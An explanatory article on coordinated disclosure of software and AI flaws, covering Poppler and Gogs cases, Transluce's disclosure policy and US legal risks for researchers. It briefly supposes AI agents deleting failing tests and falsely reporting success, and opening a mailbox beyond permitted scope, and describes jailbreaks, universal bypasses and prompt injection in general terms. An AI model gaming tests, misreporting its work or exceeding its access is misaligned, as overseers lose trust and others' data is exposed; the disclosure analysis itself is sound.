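# Coordinated disclosure and researcher protection for reports of AI safety flaws and algorithmic harm

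## How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw in a technical product tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the details. The practice developed in software security, where most flaws are programming errors that let an attacker steal data or take over a machine. Researchers now want to use it for artificial intelligence (AI) too, where the flaw may be a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions or a hiring model that lowers the scores of one group of applicants.

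Coordinated disclosure has its institutional origin in the response to the Morris worm, a program that spread through the early internet in November 1988 by copying itself from one computer to the next. Two people who had worked on the response wrote to the head of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and recommended a team on duty around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. The Computer Emergency Response Team opened at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November. Now named the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), it has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws ever since, according to its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017).

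### The parties and the steps

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists five roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder discovers the flaw and the reporter tells somebody about it. These are usually the same person, so "reporter" can cover both. The vendor makes or maintains the product. For an AI system, this is the developer, the organisation that makes or controls the model. The deployer has to apply the fix, and might be a hospital that runs the software or a shop whose customer-service bot runs on another company's model. The coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC itself, that passes the report to everyone affected and manages the timing. Users and the rest of the public generally hear about the flaw last. An organisation may hold several roles, and CERT/CC has held all five at one time or another.

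After discovering a flaw, the reporter describes it privately to the vendor through a security address or a closed form, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The address can be hard to find. GitHub, which hosts a great deal of open-source code, advises reporters who find no security policy to post a public request for a private contact, without describing the flaw. The vendor then confirms that it received the report, which doesn't commit it to any further action.

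The vendor's staff then triage the report, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is relative to everything else in the queue. If they accept the report, they write and test a repair. CERT/CC also gives the reporter the job of confirming that the repair works. Publication usually takes the form of an advisory, a short notice that describes the flaw and the remedy. The advisory often carries a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a standard identifier. Deployers still have to install the repair after publication.

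The advisory also names the reporter. When reporters aren't paid, this credit may be their only reward, and it is easily lost. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, found that GitHub collects reporters' names and shows them on its advisory pages but leaves them out of its machine-readable records. The US National Vulnerability Database omits the names altogether.

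Real cases seldom follow these steps as neatly as the list suggests. CERT/CC describes participants as repeatedly asking what to do with what they now know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The case ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to be told.

### One bug, day by day

Poppler is a free software library that other programs use to read PDF files. In spring 2025, Kevin Backhouse of GitHub Security Lab found an error in how it tracks the objects in a document. Poppler counts how many parts of the document are using an object and deletes the object when the count falls to zero. The count was a 32-bit number, which can take 2³² values (about 4.3 billion) before it wraps round to zero. Backhouse built a 3.1-kilobyte file that unpacked into a list of 2²⁴ entries and had 2⁸ pages refer to that list, which raises the count by exactly 2²⁴ × 2⁸ = 2³². Poppler then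 deletes an object that it is still using, and an attacker might be able to exploit the leftover reference to run code on the victim's computer. The attack took 12 hours to trigger in testing, so GitHub Security Lab rated the practical risk as low.

| Date (2025) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 0 | Backhouse reports the bug to the Poppler project in a private entry on its issue tracker |
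| 2 June | 60 | The project adopts a repair, a cap on the number of annotations in a file |
| 3 June | 61 | The project releases Poppler 25.06.0 and opens the private entry to the public |
| 1 July | 89 | GitHub Security Lab publishes its advisory, with credit to Backhouse and the number CVE-2025-52886 |
| 2 July | 90 | A 90-day window would have closed |

The advisory's date comes from *GHSL-2025-054*, Coopersmith's (2025) notice to a security mailing list. GitHub Security Lab's timeline lists no deadline, but the case fits within the 90 days that Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, gives vendors under its *90+30 policy*.

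GitHub Security Lab reported a second memory error to the same project, also on 3 April, but its records show no fix until its own researchers wrote one and submitted it on 3 September, day 153. The project merged it on day 179.

A fix that is ready on time may still take months to reach users, because the vendor and the deployer are often different companies. Project Zero (2026) told Dolby on 26 June 2025 about a flaw in an audio decoder that most Android phones run on incoming messages before their owners open them. Dolby's deadline was 25 September, according to Project Zero's public log, and the first fixes went out to Google's ChromeOS on 18 September. Project Zero published details of the flaw on 15 October. Samsung patched its phones on 12 November, and Google patched its Pixel phones on 5 January 2026, so for 82 days anyone could read how the flaw worked while Pixel owners had no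 fix. Project Zero partly blames Dolby's advisory to the companies that had to act, which played down the danger.

### The bargain behind the deadline

A finder who wants to protect the public could publish at once, but attackers would then learn of the flaw before a fix exists. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out the case for this "full disclosure": customers learn what is wrong with the products they own, can defend themselves and put pressure on the vendor, and other researchers can check the finding. Some people still publish this way. LevelBlue's *Exploitarium* (2026) describes an anonymous account that released an archive of attack code without the usual notice to vendors, one of several such episodes in 2026.

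The opposite policy is to tell only the vendor and wait. Silence can protect a vendor's trade secrets and spare it bad press, and some vendors enforce it through non-disclosure agreements. CERT/CC notes that data on how well secrecy works are hard to find because the flaws stay hidden. Project Zero (2019) reports that Google's researchers followed a milder version for more than a decade, letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Such delays matter more because attackers find or buy many of the same bugs.

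A deadline is a compromise between the two sides. The vendor gets a period in which the details stay private, but it knows from the start that this period will end whether or not it has acted. By July 2025, Project Zero had applied its deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published only 95 of them without a patch, so vendors fixed 95.5% in time. This is good evidence that vendors can move faster than they used to, but weaker evidence that deadlines make software safer overall. Project Zero is a team inside Google that few vendors can easily ignore, and it understands that some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline.

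A drawback of coordinated disclosure is that a few flaws become public before they are fixed. On 17 March 2026 the security company Rapid7 reported a critical flaw in Gogs, a program that organisations use to host their own code. According to Rapid7's *Authenticated RCE via Argument Injection in Gogs (NOT FIXED)* (2026), the maintainer acknowledged the report on 28 March but did not answer three further messages. Rapid7 published the flaw on 28 May, 72 days after reporting it, together with a working attack tool and advice on how to limit the danger. According to a later Rapid7 headline, the flaw was fixed by 7 June. This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that publication prompted the maintainer to act.

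The harm done by publishing an unrepaired bug depends on how much work an attacker still needs to do to turn the report into a usable attack. Project Zero argues that publication helps attackers little in the short run, because one bug is normally only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a bug of their own. That seems right for a bug in a phone's audio decoder, but it is hard to apply to Gogs, where a single flaw was enough and the tool ran in seconds.

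Project Zero and CERT/CC use the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" differently. Project Zero uses it for the older arrangement in which the vendor sets the date, and contrasts that with its own deadlines. CERT/CC uses it for the whole process of sharing information and then publishing it, which includes cases with an announced deadline.

### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

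The bugs in Poppler and Gogs are vulnerabilities in the ordinary security sense. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reproduces the CVE catalogue's definition, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit, with damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Many AI failures do not fit this definition. If a chatbot tells parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine, the error leaks no data and involves no attacker, so a security team using the definition could correctly close the report as out of scope.

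*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared AI reporting form, therefore uses the broader term "flaw". It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability in almost the same words, but includes only security policy. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The chatbot has a flaw as soon as it is apt to give the wrong dose, and the flaw leads to an incident when a parent follows the advice.

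Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they draw is that safety engineers tend to say "hazard" and security specialists tend to say "vulnerability". In practice, it helps to reserve "vulnerability" for a flaw that an attacker can exploit, since most security teams will understand the word that way.

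Reports about AI systems fall into three broad kinds. The safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is the closest to ordinary security work because it involves an attacker, a barrier and a way round it. For example, a researcher might discover that a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent will comply if the request ends in a certain string of nonsense characters. A bypass is called universal if it works across many kinds of request. People post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of finding the right place to report them.

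In misaligned behaviour, the model itself departs from what its developer or user intended, without any attacker involved. For example, a programmer asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the failing tests and reports that everything works. The programmer asked for nothing improper and the agent stayed within its access, so there is no break-in to describe in the report.

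Algorithmic harm is injury to people from the way a system treats them. The following example expands on a case sketched by Cattell and colleagues. A company sells a model for ranking job applications as free of demographic bias, and an independent auditor agrees. Later, somebody shows that the model marks down applicants with disabilities, a group the auditor never examined. Employers and applicants need to know, and the company should have a chance to fix the model. But the reporter has to show a pattern, because any such model makes mistakes and one low score doesn't prove bias.

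Existing security institutions have handled a few AI flaws, somewhat awkwardly. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT/CC published a note on it, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

### Programmes and reporters

Many organisations publish rules for receiving reports. A disclosure programme accepts reports without paying for them. The software industry group BSA defines a bug bounty as a formal programme that offers finders incentives to identify and report vulnerabilities. The incentive is normally money. A bounty has to specify what it will pay for, and a reporter who finds a serious flaw outside that list needs another channel.

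The reporter's relationship to the developer matters more than the type of programme. Outside researchers have no contract to test the system, apart from whatever terms of service come with an account. They may be banned or sued for testing without permission, but they ordinarily decide when to publish. Contracted evaluators have permission, and often better access, because the developer has hired them to look for flaws, but they usually give up control over publication. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties and also sells hired testing, describes non-disclosure as the normal expectation for hired testing. Employees may know of flaws that no outsider could find, for example from internal test results. However, they owe confidentiality to the employer they depend on for income, and a promise not to sue outside researchers does not protect them.

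A person who has just come across a flaw in an AI system has to settle roughly these questions, in this order:

1. Is it a safeguard bypass, misaligned behaviour or algorithmic harm, and has anyone already been hurt?
2. How much more testing is needed to be sure, and is that testing lawful and within the terms of the account?
3. Who can repair the flaw, and what do they need in order to reproduce it?
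4. Do other developers' systems have the same flaw, and who will tell them?
5. When will the details become public, and what would justify an earlier or a later date?
6. Has the developer's change removed the flaw, or only stopped the one example in the report?
7. What protects the reporter if the developer reacts badly? An employee or contractor should ask this one first, before sending anything.

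## How AI flaws differ from software vulnerabilities

The Poppler bug suited coordinated disclosure in several ways. The same file triggered it each time, so the maintainers could reproduce it. One change to the code fixed it. Everyone agreed that a PDF reader shouldn't let a stranger run commands, and an attacker who hadn't seen the report would have had to find the error alone. A flaw in an AI system may lack any of these features, and each one it lacks changes a step of the disclosure procedure.

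### Flaws that come and go

A language model normally chooses each piece of its answer with some randomness, so the same request can produce a harmless answer on the first try and a dangerous one on the tenth. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, published in late 2024, describes how this makes reports hard to check. Staff sometimes can't reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a screen recording. They then can't tell whether they made a mistake, the reporter did, or the behaviour appears only about once in a hundred attempts.

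If a flaw appears with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a flaw that appears once in a hundred attempts on average (p = 0.01), that chance is 18% after twenty attempts and 63% after a hundred, and it takes 299 attempts to reach 95%. A team that makes twenty attempts and closes the report if none reproduces the flaw will wrongly dismiss it about four times in five. The flaw may still be serious, because a product that receives the same kind of request a million times a day would give the bad answer about 10,000 times.

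Answers also vary for reasons other than chance. Google adds that closely related models can respond differently to the same words, and that a problem may disappear and return as the company retunes a model. The hidden instructions that a product's maker places before the user's message also affect the answer. A report about an AI flaw therefore needs a rate, such as 6 bad answers in 200 attempts, along with the model's exact version, the date and the full conversation. The developer can't treat a few clean runs as proof that a repair has worked.

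### Flaws without a patch

Security teams are used to fixes that remove the cause of a problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text where a language model will read it, and the model follows the text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this attack may never have an equivalent fix. A language model has no separate place for instructions, because it receives a run of text and predicts what comes next. He advises developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do, and to choose another technology if they can't accept the remaining risk.

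Safeguard bypasses are also hard to eliminate. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, even though the safeguards had improved, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In 2026 a universal bypass got help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers before release, and Barton-Cooper has reported bypasses as an independent researcher.

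Flaws in a machine-learning model are often harder to identify precisely than flaws in ordinary software, because data rather than a programmer's logic shapes the model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Poppler's maintainers could point to a counter that wrapped round to zero, but the developers of a chatbot that flatters its users usually can't point to a line of code that causes the flattery.

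The reporter and the developer need to agree early on what will count as a repair. It could be a lower rate of bad answers, a filter that blocks one family of attacks, or a restriction on what the system can access. If nobody knows how to repair the flaw, the reporter loses the usual reason for delaying publication, but may still have another, such as the danger of teaching attackers a method.

### Flaws in other people's models

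AI failures may transfer between models and systems, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) observes, and several organisations may have a role in reducing the harm. Ordinary software also has shared flaws, but the phone makers in the Dolby case had all installed the same decoder, and Dolby could send them an advisory. An AI bypass may work on models that rival companies trained separately, in which case there is no common component to trace or common supplier to warn everyone. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note on two bypasses that affected various GPT services.

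When a flaw affects several developers' models, a reporter who tells only one developer may leave the others exposed, and that developer's advisory could give attackers a method that still works elsewhere. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, classes universal bypasses as coordination problems, unlike bugs that belong to a single vendor. The reporter should test other models where that is lawful, or ask a coordinator to do it, before agreeing on a publication date with anyone.

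Flaws in open-weight models are harder to fix because developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. A developer can release a safer version later but can't withdraw the copies that people already have. Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, but their users generally want the patch because it protects them. When the flaw is a way to bypass a model's safeguards, the person running the model may want to misuse it and so have good reason to keep the old version.

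Other people can also retrain an open-weight model and distribute variants that its developer has never seen. *Policy Pulse* highlights these variants in its discussion of a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model that trailed the best closed models by about eight months on cybersecurity tasks. A fixed disclosure deadline does little good if the copies are still unchanged when it expires. The reporter may have to disclose only that the weakness exists and withhold the details needed to exploit it indefinitely. Even this limited disclosure helps companies choose which model to build on.

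### Disputed rules and absent victims

Security specialists argue about how serious a bug is, but almost everyone agrees that stealing passwords is wrong. By contrast, reasonable people disagree about the policies that determine whether a chatbot should write a speech for a fictional extremist or praise a poor business plan. Cattell and colleagues use the developer's own statements as the standard, defining a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. "Intent" covers the stated purpose, and "scope" includes the known limitations. Reporters can quote these statements as evidence, but if the developer describes the model's purpose vaguely, little behaviour is clearly outside it.

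The definition from Longpre and colleagues also counts breaches of implicit policies, which closes that gap but lets the developer reply that it never had such a policy. They concede that defining a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable behaviour that others may dispute. Some of these choices concern how much difference the AI makes. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, exclude an answer to a harmful question if the same answer is already available online. Experts could easily disagree about whether information scattered across web pages counts as "the same answer". A good report therefore includes the rule that the behaviour breaks and an explanation of why the behaviour breaks it, which the Poppler report did not need.

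The people harmed by an AI flaw may have no connection with the developer. When a hiring model marks down women, the employer is the customer, and the applicants may not know that a model ranked them. When a bypass of a model's safeguards helps someone plan an attack, the victims have no part in the conversation with the model. A software advisory normally reaches people who can protect themselves by installing an update, but a rejected applicant has no update to install. In these cases, telling the developer and its customers isn't enough, and a severity score that counts only damage to the user's own account will be far too low.

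Keeping an AI flaw secret may also fail to protect anyone. A chatbot that encourages delusions can harm its users without any attacker, so a private disclosure window leaves them exposed for as long as it lasts and may keep them from choosing a safer product. Privacy can still help if the developer needs a week without publicity to prepare a repair or arrange support for affected users. But the developer should have to give that reason, whereas the reporter of a software bug would usually grant the time without asking for one.

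### Transluce's two sets of rules

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, sets rules that address many of these differences. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, designed the policy to be consistent with an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish and follow rules for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

The policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

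1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious actors could exploit it and gain meaningful help from it, which could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This includes traditional threats to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also includes the most severe and least disputed safeguard weaknesses, which Transluce calls a small minority. These weaknesses either relate to high-priority dangers, such as offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or, like universal bypasses, are broad enough to be used for such purposes.

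Transluce classes most of the behaviour and safeguard problems it assesses as behavioural flaws, which are patterns that may undermine a system's reliability or trustworthiness, its users' wellbeing, the appropriateness of its answers or the validity of test results. These flaws can include serious harm, as the examples include sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), manipulation, deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. Another example is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently.

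For a security vulnerability, Transluce will generally tell the affected developer first and the public later. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days after notifying the developer before disclosing the vulnerability publicly. They can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix it. If the vulnerability may transfer to other systems, Transluce may also inform the developers of those systems and the platforms that host them.

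Behavioural flaws have no fixed period. Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose the flaw and whether to give the developer advance notice, using factors such as these:

1. Is there a reasonable, specific and feasible technical fix, or is this an unsolved scientific problem?
2. Is the developer likely to fix the flaw during a reasonable period of advance notice?
3. Would privacy during that period help or harm public safety? For instance, publication might help consumers to choose safer products without giving malicious actors much help.

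Five exceptions apply to both classes:

- Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make a biological weapon, especially when nobody can feasibly patch the system. It may give the developer more detail than the public.
- It may keep back some of its test material, including a subset of attack strings, so that it can later check whether the developer has fixed the broader problem or only the examples in the report.
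- It may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor (a commitment not to punish good-faith researchers), or that has shown a pattern of retaliating against researchers or evaluators.
- Non-disclosure agreements or other terms of privileged access may prevent it from following the policy. It will then try to keep to the policy's spirit within those terms.
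- It may remove sensitive personal information from what it publishes.

Outside researchers normally need the developer's goodwill, but under the exception for developers that retaliate, the developer needs a decent record with researchers to receive early warning. This may hurt users, who could lose the protection of a private fix because their supplier threatened someone else. Transluce can avoid this, since it says only that it "may" skip the notice.

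Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific fix, but its examples include universal bypasses, and developers disagree about whether bypasses can have one. Read strictly, the definition would put a severe bypass without a known fix in the class with no deadline and no presumption of private notice. That would be a poor result, because the details of such a bypass are the most useful to attackers. Transluce's exception for dangerous information prevents the worst consequences, but the policy would be clearer if severe bypasses counted as security vulnerabilities whether or not a fix existed.

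### The dispute over separate rules

Transluce treats a few AI flaws like ordinary vulnerabilities and applies different rules to most of them, but not everyone accepts that AI needs separate rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe two positions in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. People who focus on how the attack works consider AI flaws special because attackers exploit probabilistic rules that a model has learned from data. People who focus on the outcome reply that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability, whether it works on a database or a language model.

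There is good evidence that the ordinary process can handle leaks. In 2026 the security company Varonis found a chain of three weaknesses that could be used to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Although one of the three was a new type specific to language models, Microsoft gave the chain a CVE number, rated it critical and issued a patch, according to CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain*. Carnegie Mellon University reports that CERT/CC will now accept reports from FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and can issue CVE numbers and public notes for them. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, also recommends applying existing cybersecurity policies to machine learning.

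Google's early figures are further evidence of this. Google says that of more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, about one in six led a product team to make a change. That is close to the rate across its whole reward programme. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the programme's scope excluded the flaws that are hardest to repair.

An earlier leak in the same Microsoft assistant shows why others worry that a patch may not be enough. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months analyzing Microsoft 365 Copilot and found a flaw they named EchoLeak. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had updated its products and that customers needed to do nothing. The researchers traced the leak to a fundamental design flaw in AI agents built on language models, which Microsoft's update to one product could not remove everywhere. Both accounts can be true,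 since the update closed one route to the data and Varonis later found another.

Some advocates of separate rules also want separate institutions. Cattell and colleagues propose a catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE, for machine-learning flaws that fall outside the security definition. Developers have also cited the way AI flaws work to justify excluding them from bug bounties. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that model security issues fit poorly in such programs because they are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. OpenAI does, however, run a bounty for bypasses related to weapons of mass destruction.

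Incomplete repair isn't unique to AI. Software companies have shipped insecure products for decades and improved them in later versions, and Piao and colleagues expect AI companies to do much the same. They also suggest that the public's expectations are the real novelty. Many people expect a chatbot to refuse to write abusive letters, but nobody asks the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in them.

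Much of the disagreement goes away if developers use the outcome to decide whether to accept a report and the mechanism to decide how to handle it. A data leak belongs in the security queue whatever caused it. The developer then needs to know whether the cause is a bug it can remove or a model tendency it can only contain, because that affects how to repair the flaw, how to test the repair and when to publish. Harms outside the security definition, such as discrimination or flattery, remain in dispute, and the outcome argument does not help with them.

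### Google's reasons and the reply

Safeguard bypasses fall between the two positions. Google has explained most fully why it won't pay for them, giving three reasons in 2024. First, a bypass typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Second, Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to tell whether two bypasses are duplicates. Third, a model may have an infinite number of possible bypasses, so stopping them all could be completely infeasible.

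Google kept the exclusion when it opened a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025. The programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its main products, and also covers theft of sensitive data or a model's parameters. It excludes prompt injections, bypasses and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In effect, Google pays according to what an attack achieves. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct people with concerns about content to the feedback buttons inside each product. These buttons capture the model version and the context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model over the longer term.

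Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and no way to follow the report. A separate form for illegal content comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Both have room to report a single bad answer but not to describe the method behind a bypass, which the developer needs to know to prevent more such answers.

They also reject the claim that repairs must take long-term effort, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of bypasses with a few examples. This answers Google's point about infinity, since a model's endlessly many bypasses can fall into a manageable number of classes, just as endlessly many malicious files might exploit the one error in Poppler. Nobody has settled how many classes there are or how quickly attackers invent new ones, so it is unclear how widely the reply applies. Research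 by one of the two suggests that developers' efforts make a difference. It found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses, built from simple public techniques, in only two of the four leading models it examined.

Google's other reasons make a reasonable case against bounties for every bypass, but a much weaker one against a private channel where a researcher can describe a severe bypass and get a reply. The argument that a bypass affects only the user's own session holds for a rude joke but not for a weapon, which would harm other people. Severity is still hard to judge. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists it among the questions that the NCSC and AISI left open when they broadly welcomed bounties for bypasses, particularly where nobody knows how a customer will use the model. The problem of duplicates is mainly about who gets the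 money. An unpaid channel avoids most of it, and Anthropic already runs one for bypasses that help with cyberattacks.

### Sorting four flaws

The differences above can serve as tests for a new report. In the table, the entries for the bypass and the flattering chatbot follow categories that Transluce names. The entries for the hiring model and the agent that exceeds its permissions apply Transluce's tests by analogy, because its policy mentions neither case.

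| Flaw | Do people agree that it is wrong? | Would the details help an attacker? | Is there a specific fix? | Who gets hurt? | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A universal bypass of a chatbot's safeguards | Yes, where it gives access to help with weapons or cyberattacks | Yes, greatly | Disputed; the developer may be able to block the class | Mostly people outside the conversation | Private notice to every affected developer; publish that it exists within about 60 days, and withhold the method |
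| Flattery that reinforces a user's delusions | Mostly, but people dispute where support becomes harm | Hardly | Uncertain; may need retraining | The user and people close to them | Decide case by case; short notice or none if users are in danger now |
| A hiring ranker that disadvantages women | Yes in principle, but people dispute how to measure fairness | Hardly | Sometimes; employers can stop using the ranker at once | Applicants, who are not the developer's customers | Tell the developer and the employers; publish early if they keep using it |
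| An agent that leaves its permitted scope | Yes, if somebody set clear limits | Only if an outsider can provoke it | Often for the access, less often for the tendency | The user, or the owners of whatever the agent reaches | Private notice if an outsider can provoke it; otherwise decide case by case |

The form that Longpre and colleagues designed begins with two questions that help with such cases: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The flattering chatbot has probably harmed people already and is probably not something an attacker could use, which favours early publication. When a researcher finds a bypass that nobody has yet misused, it has probably harmed no one but could be used by an attacker, which favours private notice.

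The agent is the hardest of the four to classify. Suppose a company lets an agent edit the files in one folder, and a tester finds that it has also opened a colleague's mailbox. If a stranger can cause this by sending an email, the company has a data leak, and the tester should report it privately like any other. If the agent does it unprompted in one run out of fifty, because the mailbox holds something useful for its task, there is no attacker. The behaviour may then be very hard to train away, although the company can cut off the agent's access to the mailbox the same day.

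The tester could sensibly send two reports. One would describe the open access and set a short deadline, because the fix is easy. The other would describe the tendency, including how often and under what conditions it appeared. This second report would go to the developer of the underlying model, because its other customers may have given their agents access to much more than a mailbox.

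## Legal protection and account access for outside researchers

Measuring how often an AI system misbehaves takes many attempts. A developer's monitoring software can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks a chatbot three hundred times how to make a nerve agent from someone who wants to make one, so the developer may close the account before the researcher has enough data for a report. Testing also carries legal risks, because its legality mostly depends on whether the system's owner allowed it, and developers have seldom said clearly whether they do.

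### What a tester risks

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits people from accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn that a developer could sue researchers for using its model in an unintended way, though they say the law on attacks against models is complicated. A researcher with a paid account can argue that the developer authorized their access. The Supreme Court strengthened this argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it ruled that people don't exceed their authorized access merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The argument is much weaker if the researcher's prompt causes an agent to open a stranger's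 files.

Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so a company may be able to sue someone who bypasses such a measure to study a program, even if they copy nothing. A violation can also be a crime if it is willful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

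The terms of service are a contract between the developer and the account holder. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of popular AI systems, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited jailbreaks and much other testing. A user who breaks the terms can lose the account or face a lawsuit. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that if they knowingly infringe copyright and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

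Losing the account is the most likely of these outcomes. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. Co-author Reid Southen, an artist, had shown that Midjourney's system produced what he called visual plagiarism, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and opening a new account is difficult because the company may also block their credit card and email address.

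Fear of a ban also affects what people study. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they might test text instead of images, or pick a harmless kind of attack over a dangerous one. Some use open-weight models because nobody can switch off a copy on their own computer. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it can't show how many others gave up.

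Suspensions have continued. In October 2026 a security researcher who posts as log4j reported that OpenAI had disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse", according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese news article. The researcher had recently posted about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, but denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit flaws. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what activity led to the ban. The case is good evidence that a banned researcher may not learn what they did wrong, though not that OpenAI punishes research.

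Lawsuits seem much rarer. Longpre and colleagues cite legal threats against ordinary security researchers, along with one dispute over a language model. In 2024 OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had in effect hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright suit. The Times was not a typical researcher, since it had sued first and could afford lawyers. But the episode suggests a developer may call testing "hacking" when the results are damaging.

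### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

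The policy guides federal prosecutors, and the Department can withdraw it without asking Congress. It doesn't stop a company from suing under the same Act, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws.

It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers. The definition mentions safety as a reason for doing the research, but the research has to investigate a security flaw. The policy clearly covers a researcher who makes a chatbot leak another customer's messages, but it may not cover one who counts how often the chatbot produces racist answers. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, told the White House's science office that testers of toxic content and other non-security harms remain legally exposed, and it has urged the Department to amend the policy. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer,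 was more cautious in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, saying that the language doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

Researchers who type offensive questions into their own accounts probably face little risk of prosecution. Prosecutors would struggle to show that they had broken into anything, with or without the policy. The gap in the policy matters more for researchers testing an agent that can reach other people's data, because they may need the policy's protection while studying a tendency that isn't clearly a security flaw.

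### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, may grant temporary exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already have one. In the cycle that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for another to cover "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. It would have included research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

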